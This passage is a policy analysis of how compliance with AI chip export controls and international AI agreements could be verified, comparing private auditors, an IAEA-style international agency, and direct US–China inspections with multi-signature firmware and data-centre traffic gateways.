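The bribes could also be far larger. Grunewald's cost figures imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, so 1,000 diverted chips would be worth $50 million. An auditor earning $3,000 for a visit might find a small share of that hard to refuse. Random assignment would at least prevent a smuggler from knowing far in advance whom to bribe. Sending two auditors from different firms on each visit would make bribery harder still, and the plan is cheap enough to allow this.

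Chip smugglers have also gone further to deceive investigators than Gujarat's factories did. Smugglers have built dummy servers, whereas the factories mostly needed an auditor willing to write down a convenient number. Changing who pays auditors can motivate them to find the truth, but they also need the skill to do so.

The operator of CSET's landmark servers would face different incentives. If BIS appointed one operator for all chips, importers couldn't choose a lenient one, but BIS would have no other operator to compare it with. If the chipmakers chose and paid the operator, much of the original conflict of interest would return.

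Evidence from the clothing industry suggests that the party relying on an audit may do even better with its own staff. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways a global clothing brand sourced auditors for its suppliers' factories, and found that the brand's in-house auditors recorded more violations. For chips, the equivalent would be inspectors employed by BIS. They might be stricter than contractors, but BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

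### Finding and supervising enough auditors

BIS has no accreditation system for chip auditors yet, and few firms have the full range of skills. Accountants know how to follow invoices and inspection companies have staff in many countries, but neither necessarily knows how to spot a fake GPU or check an attestation. Chipmakers do, and the IAPS plan would let manufacturers apply for accreditation. But if Nvidia audited its own customers, the auditor would not be independent of the seller.

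Fewer than 20 teams, each making one visit a week, could cover a million chips at Grunewald's rate. Finding enough separate firms would be harder. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the study area. If only three qualified to audit chips, random assignment would make little difference, and BIS might hesitate to disqualify one.

Auditors can also come to see things from their clients' point of view, particularly if they hope to sell them other services. The United States tried to address this in financial auditing after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A 2002 law created a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still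 choose and pay their auditors.

A similar body for chip auditors could take over some of the supervision from BIS, which may need the help. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. But Commerce OIG, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, found weaknesses in how BIS selects high-risk shipments for its own checks on foreign buyers, records the results and follows up on violations. An agency with these problems would struggle to judge other people's inspections. It might also fail to act on good ones. The drop in pollution in Gujarat presumably depended on the regulator punishing offenders; in the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

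Without good supervision, audits can become a formality. In *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, Carlson, a consultant, and Huneke, a lawyer, cite a US Senate report on American chips in Russian weapons, in which an audit official at one company called its audits of distributors "not difficult" and "scripted". They argue that a few bad actors probably account for most diversion, so auditors should concentrate on the riskiest customers instead of giving everyone the same easy test. BIS could do this under the Gujarat system by sending more auditors to risky sites while still choosing the audit firm for each site at random.

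### Spying and restricted access

An inspector inside a data centre may learn how many chips a company has, how it arranges them, who its customers are and where its security is weak. Avellar and Grunewald would have the company supply a floor plan or rack map before the visit, and inspectors would upload geotagged photographs and inventory records to a BIS-managed database. These records would help BIS catch false reports, but they would make the database an even better target for spies than a list of chips and their addresses. A host state might reasonably suspect that American intelligence agencies would use the database too.

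Auditors could collect less. An inspector could check the serial numbers and attestations on site, leave the photographs there in a sealed store, and send BIS only the result. BIS would open the store if it had reason to doubt the report. The host state could also screen the inspectors or require that some of them be its own citizens, though it could pressure local inspectors more easily.

Auditors also depend on others for access to evidence. To know which chips should be in a building, they need export filings that BIS holds and does not publish, so BIS would have to build a secure way to share them. These filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. For attestation, auditors need Nvidia's reference values and revocation data. The data centre's operator controls entry and can ask for notice, keep some rooms closed or insist on an escort. If auditors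 have to negotiate these terms with the importer that hired them, the importer can weaken the audit before it begins.

BIS could prevent this by writing the terms of access into the export licence, so that an importer that refused entry would lose its permission to buy. It has linked audits to export rights before. Faegre Drinker's *BIS Orders Company to Conduct External Audit in Settlement* describes a 2014 settlement in which BIS required a company that had broken export rules to hire an unaffiliated auditor. If the company failed to submit the results within 15 months, BIS could suspend its export privileges for a year.

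Licence terms do much less where the host state obstructs the auditor. According to Carlson and Huneke, China has made it harder for its nationals to help enforce other countries' rules, even when they are outside China. The Commerce Department and other US agencies have also warned that third-party audits may not be a credible source of information on forced labour in Xinjiang, so the department would find it hard to accept a private auditor's word about a Chinese customer. Private auditors therefore suit countries such as Malaysia, whose governments would let them work and whose companies want more American chips. In China, an auditor accredited by Washington would look like an arm of the US government, and Washington would have the same doubts about one accredited by Beijing.

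## The case for an international agency

The US and Chinese governments would reject each other's auditors, but both might accept inspectors from an international agency. The inspectors would come from many countries, and in a well-designed agency neither government could dismiss them or rewrite their findings.

Countries that import chips also have reasons to prefer an agency. Foreigners would still check Malaysia's data centres, for example, but Malaysia would have helped write the rules. It could also challenge an unfair verdict before a board on which it had a vote, whereas it has no vote in the US Commerce Department. A single standard would spare companies from proving the same facts to several governments in different formats, and small countries could rely on the agency's experts instead of hiring their own.

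### Who proposes an agency

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for advanced AI, monitor compliance and help spread its benefits. Under a linked "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear material. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its certification would soon fall behind.

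The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a technical body to track chips, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the body had certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide a diversion by reporting the chips as scrap.

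Each plan lacks some of the benefits claimed for an international agency. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure importers but could not act as an intermediary between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes both countries but gives smaller ones little voice. Its council could add members, but at first the United States and China would decide which other countries could even join its debates.

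Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that seven would keep a register of where chips are, while only three would inspect chip factories. In one version, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners would register their chips with a central regulator, and every sale would require an update. But a register is reliable only if the chip identities in it are accurate, so factory inspections may deserve more attention than they get.

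### Approving the design

*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest account of what an agency would do before a chip is sold. In this design, a second, smaller processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It monitors what the chip does and can prove facts about it to outsiders. Nobody has built a version secure enough for a treaty.

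The agency would first have to approve a design. Reviewing an existing commercial one would be quicker, but companies often cut security testing to release a product sooner. Reviewers can also miss a deliberate weakness. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted a random-number generator that relied on two unexplained constants. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret that made the output predictable, and many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency did so. The institute withdrew the generator in 2014.

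If several countries designed the processor together, each would have to justify such choices to the others. Aarne and Petrie think reviewers could probably check existing software and chip logic well enough, but that the enclosure may need a new joint design because physical security is a less mature science.

### Watching the factory

A factory could still build something other than the approved design. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest several safeguards, to be run by the agency, by its main member states or by both:

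1. The manufacturing equipment would make only the approved design, and changing it would need authorisation from an agency representative.
2. Cameras and resident staff would watch the factory continuously, with perhaps one person from each major bloc on site at any time.
3. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and a random draw would decide which testing site received it.
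4. Devices would travel between sites in packaging that shows tampering.
5. A random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, would undergo much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of some of the circuits.
6. Each customer would receive a random selection of devices.

The sampling rate determines how much cheating the fifth safeguard would catch. Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 compromised chips into production. Each has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of catching at least one is

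1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Aarne and Petrie give the right percentage, but in a footnote they describe this formula as the chance that no compromised chip is sampled. The chance of catching at least one rises to 95% if 3,000 chips are compromised and falls to about 10% if 100 are. These figures assume that the tests always recognise a compromised chip. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 would fall to 39%.

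Sampling works best against a state that wants thousands of doctored chips for a secret training run. It would do little to stop the theft of an AI model, which may take only one compromised device. The agency could test more chips, but thorough testing may ruin them. At about $50,000 a chip, testing 1 in 1,000 would cost $50 million per million chips produced. A 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 compromised chips would require testing about 3% of production, which would cost $1.5 billion per million chips.

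Random allocation is a cheaper defence. If 1,000 of a million chips were compromised, an attacker that bought 10,000 would receive about ten of the compromised ones. To get the rest, it would have to rig the allocation as well as tamper with chips at the factory.

Resident staff could also compile an independent register of chip keys, so the agency would not have to trust the chipmaker. This would be practical because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips.

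Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as its territory. But Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. An international agency for chips would need China to tolerate a similar arrangement in Taiwan and to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

Factory checks do not help with chips that have already been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an agency with government records should do much better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000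 H100s. To find smaller ones, the agency would need tips from whistleblowers or national intelligence services.

### What existing agencies do with evidence

The IAEA depends as little as it can on equipment that the inspected country controls. Its inspectors put their own seals on containers of nuclear material and install their own cameras. If someone opens a container between visits, the broken seal shows it. An AI agency could likewise install its own landmark servers and aim its own cameras at the outside of the server racks. It could then detect a moved chip even if the owner had learned to forge the chip's signature.

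An agency can also help countries check signatures without holding any of their secret keys. The International Civil Aviation Organization runs a directory for electronic passports. Each country signs its passports under its own root key, and the directory distributes the public certificates and lists of revoked ones. Someone who broke into the directory could cause confusion at borders but could not sign a false passport. An AI agency could run a similar directory for the certificates and reference values of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

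But ICAO's directory does not show whether a country has issued a genuine passport in a false name, and a chip directory would not show whether a chipmaker had certified a chip that did not exist. The agency would need staff at the factory to catch that.

The CTBTO, which monitors the ban on nuclear tests, reduces arguments about its neutrality by leaving each country to decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Its stations detect the shock waves and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. The host country usually operates the station, but equipment there signs the data so that other countries can detect later changes. A centre in Vienna analyses the data and also passes them on to countries.

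If an AI agency did the same with chip evidence, the United States and China could each run their own verifier on identical data. Neither would have to accept the agency's verdict, and a country without its own experts could use the agency's analysis. But chip evidence is more sensitive than earthquake records, so members would probably agree to share chip locations long before they agreed to share records of how the chips were used.

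The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to protect trade secrets since it began inspecting chemical plants in 1997. Its inspectors can set their analysis equipment to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches. They learn whether a banned substance is present without learning the company's recipe. An instrument for data centres could likewise report only whether a chip was at its declared site.

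Concerns about confidentiality can prevent an agency from being created. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and the ban still has no inspectorate. To avoid a similar fight, Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters and might limit inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

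### The Iraq inspections and national intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It relied heavily on experts lent by governments, whom Iraq repeatedly accused of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly without the knowledge of the commission's leaders. American officials said their intelligence work had supported the inspections.

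The reports helped discredit UNSCOM, whose inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The UN replaced it with a commission that employed its own inspectors, but Iraq did not let them in until November 2002.

The temptation to spy would be at least as strong in a data centre, where a spy could try to steal the AI model. An agency could reduce the risk by employing its inspectors directly and letting the host country examine their equipment before a visit. Aarne and Petrie also propose screening factory staff for links to intelligence services.

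The agency would still need help from intelligence services to find hidden chips. It could accept their tips without giving information in return, and look for its own evidence before accusing anyone. But the tips would influence where it looked, so if most came from the United States, the agency might make most of its surprise visits to US rivals.

### Speed, skills and money

International agencies are slow to set up. The IAEA did not agree its model for today's comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have its inspection model in about 2040. Some advocates hope to move much faster. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson called in 2025 for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to a first version of a UN-convened agency by 2028.

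A new international agency could begin by interviewing engineers and counting servers while research on more technical checks continued. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need relatively little preparation. The other three rely on the chips' own security features or on devices attached to the chips, and cheats could probably get around these until much more research has been done.

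An established agency would also have to make decisions quickly. In an emergency, Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten some limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Fixing firmware quickly would be harder, because review or signature by several governments would delay fixes even longer than review by one. Letting chipmakers release urgent fixes before the review would avoid the delay, but a government could use that exception to insert a back door.

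The agency would struggle to hire people who could conduct such a review. The best candidates work for chipmakers, which pay far more than the UN. The IAEA normally limits its professional staff to seven years, which brings in new people but forces out experienced ones. If an AI agency had the same limit, many inspectors would presumably go on to work for the companies they had inspected, so they might be reluctant to offend a future employer.

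The agency's budget would be modest. Inspecting all 20.2 million advanced chips would cost about $50 million a year at the rate IAPS's Grunewald estimated for private auditors. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections. The large powers could easily afford chip inspections even if they cost several times the estimate.

The agency's funding might not be reliable. Under the draft treaty, the council members would fund the regular budget, so at first all the money would come from the United States and China. Either could punish the agency for an unwelcome finding by paying late. A levy on new chips, collected at the factory, would be harder to withhold. At 0.1% of the price of a $50,000 chip, it would raise $50 million for every million chips sold.

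### When a country refuses

The agency could report a violation but could not force anyone to end it. The IAEA cannot choose its inspectors freely, because countries may reject individuals. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. In 2022 it had removed 27 IAEA cameras, and inspectors could not later work out how many centrifuges it had built while the cameras were gone. A similar gap in a chip register would be hard to repair, because the missing chips could have been moved anywhere by the time inspectors returned.

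When the IAEA finds a violation, it reports to its 35-country board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed. Nvidia took about as long to go from the H100 to its Vera Rubin chips, two generations later.

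Chip evidence could shorten the first part of this process, since an agency would notice within a day or so if a country's chips stopped replying, but it could not settle the political disputes that followed. The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions, so neither could be outvoted. To compensate, the draft has both countries continue to check each other with their own inspectors and intelligence services.

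Belfield's proposed threat to withhold new chips would give an agency more leverage over countries that import them. Many steps in making advanced chips each depend on only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, so a country that expelled the inspectors would have few other places to buy. The threat would not work against the United States, which designs most of the chips, and would be weaker against China, which has its own chipmakers.

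### Britain's compact and the prospects for an agency

In September 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments, and that Australia could provide one.

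On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check whether AI developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Britain's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement does not mention chips or a new agency, and it describes independent checks only on companies. But if countries agreed to check developers, the experts would need evidence that developers could not falsify, which chips might eventually supply.

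The main obstacle is the US government. In September, President Trump rejected Britain's push for global AI rules, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). As of 4 December, Burnham still had to overcome American reservations and pressure from technology companies, with very little time to do so, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

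Chinese commentators are more open to a UN role, partly because it could weaken American control of the chip trade. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) describes an article in a state-run newspaper by Liao Fan, who heads an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Liao criticised efforts to build exclusive blocs in semiconductors and called for UN-centred regulation and shared security protocols, which falls short of inviting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

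Countries that want an agency could start without either power, for instance by testing location checks on one another's chips. But they would soon need Nvidia's help to confirm which chips were genuine and what firmware they should be running, and the US government could forbid Nvidia from helping.

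## The case for rival states checking each other

The United States and China could also check each other directly, without an agency. Each government would send its own inspectors and rely on their results, so neither would have to judge whether a third party was honest. A rival has a stronger motive to find violations than any other candidate. Nvidia might lose a customer by reporting missing chips, while China would want its inspectors to find undeclared chips in the United States.

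If rival states do not check each other, there may be no verifier at all. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that cloud companies could act as trusted intermediaries for domestic rules, but that rival states may not find an organisation they would all allow to look deeply into their AI programmes.

Direct checks are also easier to accept because each government submits only to what it can demand in return. But an inspector eager to find a violation may exaggerate one, or steal secrets during the inspection. Other countries might dismiss an American accusation against China as propaganda, so these checks would be much more useful to the two rivals than to anyone else.

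Rival states can share control of the chips as well as inspect them. If chips accept a new rule only after several governments have signed it, no single government can change the rules alone. Arms control has given states decades of experience with mutual inspection, but very little with shared signing keys.

### American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory and called them a cover for spying. It accepted them in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and the first inspectors arrived a month later. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors.

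Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, because the factory there still made a permitted long-range missile that looked much like a banned one. In March 1990, during a dispute over how a new American X-ray scanner should work, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the factory without letting the inspectors scan them. The two governments settled the dispute, and the inspections continued until 2001, as scheduled in the treaty.

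The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which took effect in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons. It gave every missile an identification number and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections.

These inspections depended on political relations. The countries suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. The treaty expired in February 2026. The INF Treaty had collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence had detected that missile years after inspections under the INF Treaty ended.

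Counting chips could work much like counting missiles, although there are millions of chips. Checking how a state uses its chips is much harder, because the state can load different software in minutes.

### Argentina and Brazil's joint agency

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear plants that no outsider inspected, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. Their presidents began visiting each other's once-secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission, so neither can outvote the other.

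ABACC avoids some of the staffing problems of a large agency. It has a small permanent office in Rio de Janeiro and calls on a list of roughly 100 inspectors, most of whom otherwise work for their own country's nuclear organisations. This lets the two countries use their best specialists without hiring them away from those jobs. The same arrangement would be awkward for AI chips, because a Huawei engineer might learn a great deal from a week inside an American AI data centre.

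The arrangement has lasted for more than 30 years without a serious accusation of cheating, so nobody knows how well it would handle one. The IAEA also supports it by inspecting the same plants under a four-way agreement. In 2004 Brazil used panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying that it had to protect the design. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that the inspectors could look at the pipes and valves around the centrifuges instead.

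Argentina and Brazil had mostly settled their rivalry before they set up ABACC. The United States and China would be inspecting each other while still rivals, so the American and Soviet experience is the better guide.

### Who supplies the instrument

Inspectors can count missiles by eye, but to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, they need to measure its radiation. A detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. Neither side can be sure of a detector supplied by the other, because the inspector's might record secrets and the host's might be rigged to approve everything.

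From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device called an information barrier. It takes a full measurement of an object but shows only a red or green light, which can indicate, for example, whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. They demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has used one.

One partial solution is to build several identical instruments and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle. This makes rigging them in advance risky. But the host will not let the inspector take home the instrument that measured the warhead, since it might contain secrets, so the inspector can't check whether someone altered it later.

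Simpler electronics also help. In 2019 two Princeton researchers built an information barrier around the 6502, the 1970s processor used in the Apple II. Nobody designing a chip then would have thought to plant a back door for a future warhead inspection. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors to check, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

AI chips that report on themselves raise the same problem of trust as a detector supplied by the host or, if American chips are used in a Chinese data centre, by the inspector. Rival states could share control of the chip's rules, put two competing security processors in it, or take measurements from outside so that they don't have to trust the chip.

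### Rules that need several signatures

Aarne and Petrie propose that several states share control of the security processor beside each AI chip. The factory would store the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, in this processor. Updates would work as follows:

- Every approver must sign a new version of the firmware, which includes the rules that the chip enforces.
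- Each version expires after a set time, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the device locks.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

Requiring every approver's signature protects states that might be outvoted. Without this requirement, a majority could write a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. But the requirement also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes this problem worse, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key.

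Owners would have little reason to install stricter rules if the old version didn't expire. Until it does, a state could delay the update on its own chips and be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid. A shorter lifetime for each version reduces this advantage but gives the approvers less time to agree on the next one.

### Five states with one key each

In a *k*-of-*n* arrangement, any *k* of the *n* key holders can approve an action. To block it, enough of them must refuse that fewer than *k* remain, which takes

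*n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

(Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If an action needs 3 of 5 signatures and two states refuse, the other three can still approve it.)

Suppose five states each hold one key. If a new rule needs all five signatures, any state can veto it. If an operating licence needs only one signature, a chip's owner is denied a licence only when all five states refuse. The one-signature licence protects each state from being shut down by the others, which is the main fear of countries that import chips. But it also lets each state license its own secret training run, so the licence would restrain only companies that none of the five wanted to protect.

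With 3-of-5 voting, no single state can veto a rule, but three states can impose one on the other two. Cheating is harder because a state needs the help of two others to license its own chips, but three hostile states can cut off its licences.

The number of signatures also affects what happens if someone steals a key. The table assumes that each state has a 10% chance of refusing to sign something reasonable, that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, and that all these events are independent.

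| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block | Chance that a reasonable action passes | Chance that thieves have enough keys to forge approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 99.999% | 23% |

States don't vote independently, so 3-of-5 voting is not as good a compromise as these figures suggest. If three of the five are close allies, they can pass any rule and withhold any licence, and the other two have no real power. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A state might accept majority voting if it could not tell whether it would end up in the majority.

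Different actions could need different numbers of signatures, as Petrie and Aarne's technical report allows. For example, new limits might need all five and urgent security fixes only three. Each state would still need experts to read the code, since three allies could hide a new limit in a supposed fix.

### Deadlock and secret extensions

If the approvers can't agree on a new version or an extension before the current version expires, all the chips lock. An approver could use the approaching deadline to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie's most worrying case is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign the new version, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

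If a majority could extend the current version, it would be harder to block an extension to force concessions from the others, because three of the five states would have to refuse. A majority rule works less well with only three approvers, since any two could block an extension and make demands of the third.

If a single signature were enough for an extension, nobody could cause a deadlock alone, but a state could cheat by signing twice. It could publicly approve a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

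The number of signatures needed for an extension therefore affects both the risk of a secret extension and the risk of deadlock. If an extension needs *e* of five signatures, *e* states can secretly extend an old version, and 6 − *e* states can block an extension. When *e* is three, it takes three states to do either. Raising *e* to four means that a secret extension takes four states, but it also lets two states cause a deadlock.

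Aarne and Petrie suggest two further remedies for conflicting signatures. First, chips could attest to which version they are running and refuse to return to an older one, but a cheating state might then claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Second, each approver's private key could be kept inside a security processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and everyone would have to trust those processors too.

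A deadlock would do less harm if expired chips fell back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of locking. The rules might allow small computations but not the development of advanced AI. Hospitals and banks could keep working while governments argued, and no state could use the deadline to threaten them. But Aarne and Petrie consider this very difficult to build into early versions.

### Two security processors that must agree

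Shared signatures don't help if the processor that checks them has a back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two security processors that follow the same specification, one made by each bloc. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in the American processor could make it approve a forbidden computation, but the Chinese processor would still reject it.

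Other countries could also trust the device, as long as they didn't think the two blocs were colluding. The second processor might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie think would be tolerable.

Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Each bloc could build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosure for the other's chips, since each bloc would want its rival's enclosure to be hard to break. They reject the same swap for the processors, because a hidden flaw might let the bloc that made them shut down its rival's chips.

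Duplicate processors seem to have a version of that problem too. Forging approval would require control of both processors, but a back door in one would be enough to lock the chip, because a wrong answer from either could cause a mismatch. For checking past behaviour, it would be safer if a mismatch triggered an inspection and left the chip running.

By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, AI chips with built-in security features would also take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding security parts to existing chips would be quicker, but those parts would be easier to separate from the chips.

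### Recording a data centre's traffic

Some researchers now want to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey that found no single technique was enough to rule out that a highly capable state had sabotaged a chip. An attacker could, for example, change the chemical make-up of some transistors without altering the visible circuit.

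They propose to monitor the wires between a data centre and the outside world instead. It would work like this:

1. A gateway device on the wires computes a hash of all the traffic going in and out. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state.
2. The inspected state stores the original traffic, which the hashes prevent it from altering later.
3. The inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the inspected state has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
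4. Computers there repeat the calculations to see whether the declared AI model really produces those outputs, then check whether the work was allowed. The inspecting state learns the result without seeing the data.

The gateway raises the same question as a warhead detector, since the inspecting state needs it to work correctly inside the other state's building. A passive splitter (a piece of glass that divides the light in an optical fibre) guards against leaked secrets by giving the inspected state a copy of everything sent to the inspecting state. The inspected state can then compute the hashes itself and compare them. The splitter has no software or transistors, so both sides can examine it.

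The inspected state might also try to hide messages in details of the traffic, such as its exact timing or the freely chosen numbers in packet headers. The gateway therefore changes the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones. Both states help generate the random numbers, so neither can choose them.

The secure facility could also use duplication. Each state would bring its own computers, run the same sample and compare the answers. Matching the answers is difficult because an AI model can give slightly different outputs when a chip adds numbers in a different order, so the data centre would have to record details such as how many requests it processed together. The states would also need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, since a hardware fault and a failed attempt to cheat can look alike.

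| | Inspected state | Inspecting state |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | Storage for the traffic, and its own computers to check the hashes and samples | Equipment to hash the traffic, and its own computers to check the samples |
| Sees | All its own data, and everything sent to the inspecting state | Hashes, their timing and the agreed results of checks |
| Must still trust | That the inspecting state's equipment has no hidden way to send data out | That all traffic passes through the gateway and that no secret data centre exists |

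### What the samples can catch

The number of samples needed does not depend on how busy the data centre is. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of detecting false records if they make up 0.1% of the total. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips at the factory.

Suppose a data centre sends out 1,000 terabytes a day, inspectors check 3,200 records a day, and the state wants to smuggle out a secretly trained 1-terabyte model disguised as ordinary answers. If it does so in one day, 0.1% of the traffic is false, and the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching it. If it takes ten days, only 0.01% is false, but the inspectors make 32,000 checks, so the chance is still 96% and the state gains nothing by going slowly. These figures assume that all records are the same size and that inspectors always recognise a false one when they check it.

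The state could try to bypass the gateway by carrying the model out on a disk or using a hidden radio, so the method also needs guards and cameras. It could also leave the model in the data centre and use it there. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the outside connections does not directly prevent secret work, only the export of its results. More taps between the machines inside could help, but they would have to handle far more data.

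The gateway should be fairly quick to develop. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Unlike a new chip, the gateway would also work with existing data centres. Baker and colleagues include similar taps in their six layers of verification, along with power sensors, which could reveal that the chips were doing more work than the declared tasks required.

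### Chips at undeclared sites

A gateway provides no evidence about a data centre that doesn't have one. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones, and Cankaya and colleagues leave finding hidden ones out of their proposal. Finding them may be the harder task, since public sources do not show which buildings hold most of the world's advanced AI chips. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore still depend on tracking chips, even if every declared data centre had a perfect gateway.

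The INF Treaty had a similar weakness. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Moscow had supplied them before signing the treaty and had not mentioned them in the negotiations. American inspectors could visit only declared Soviet sites, so they had no chance to find the missiles.

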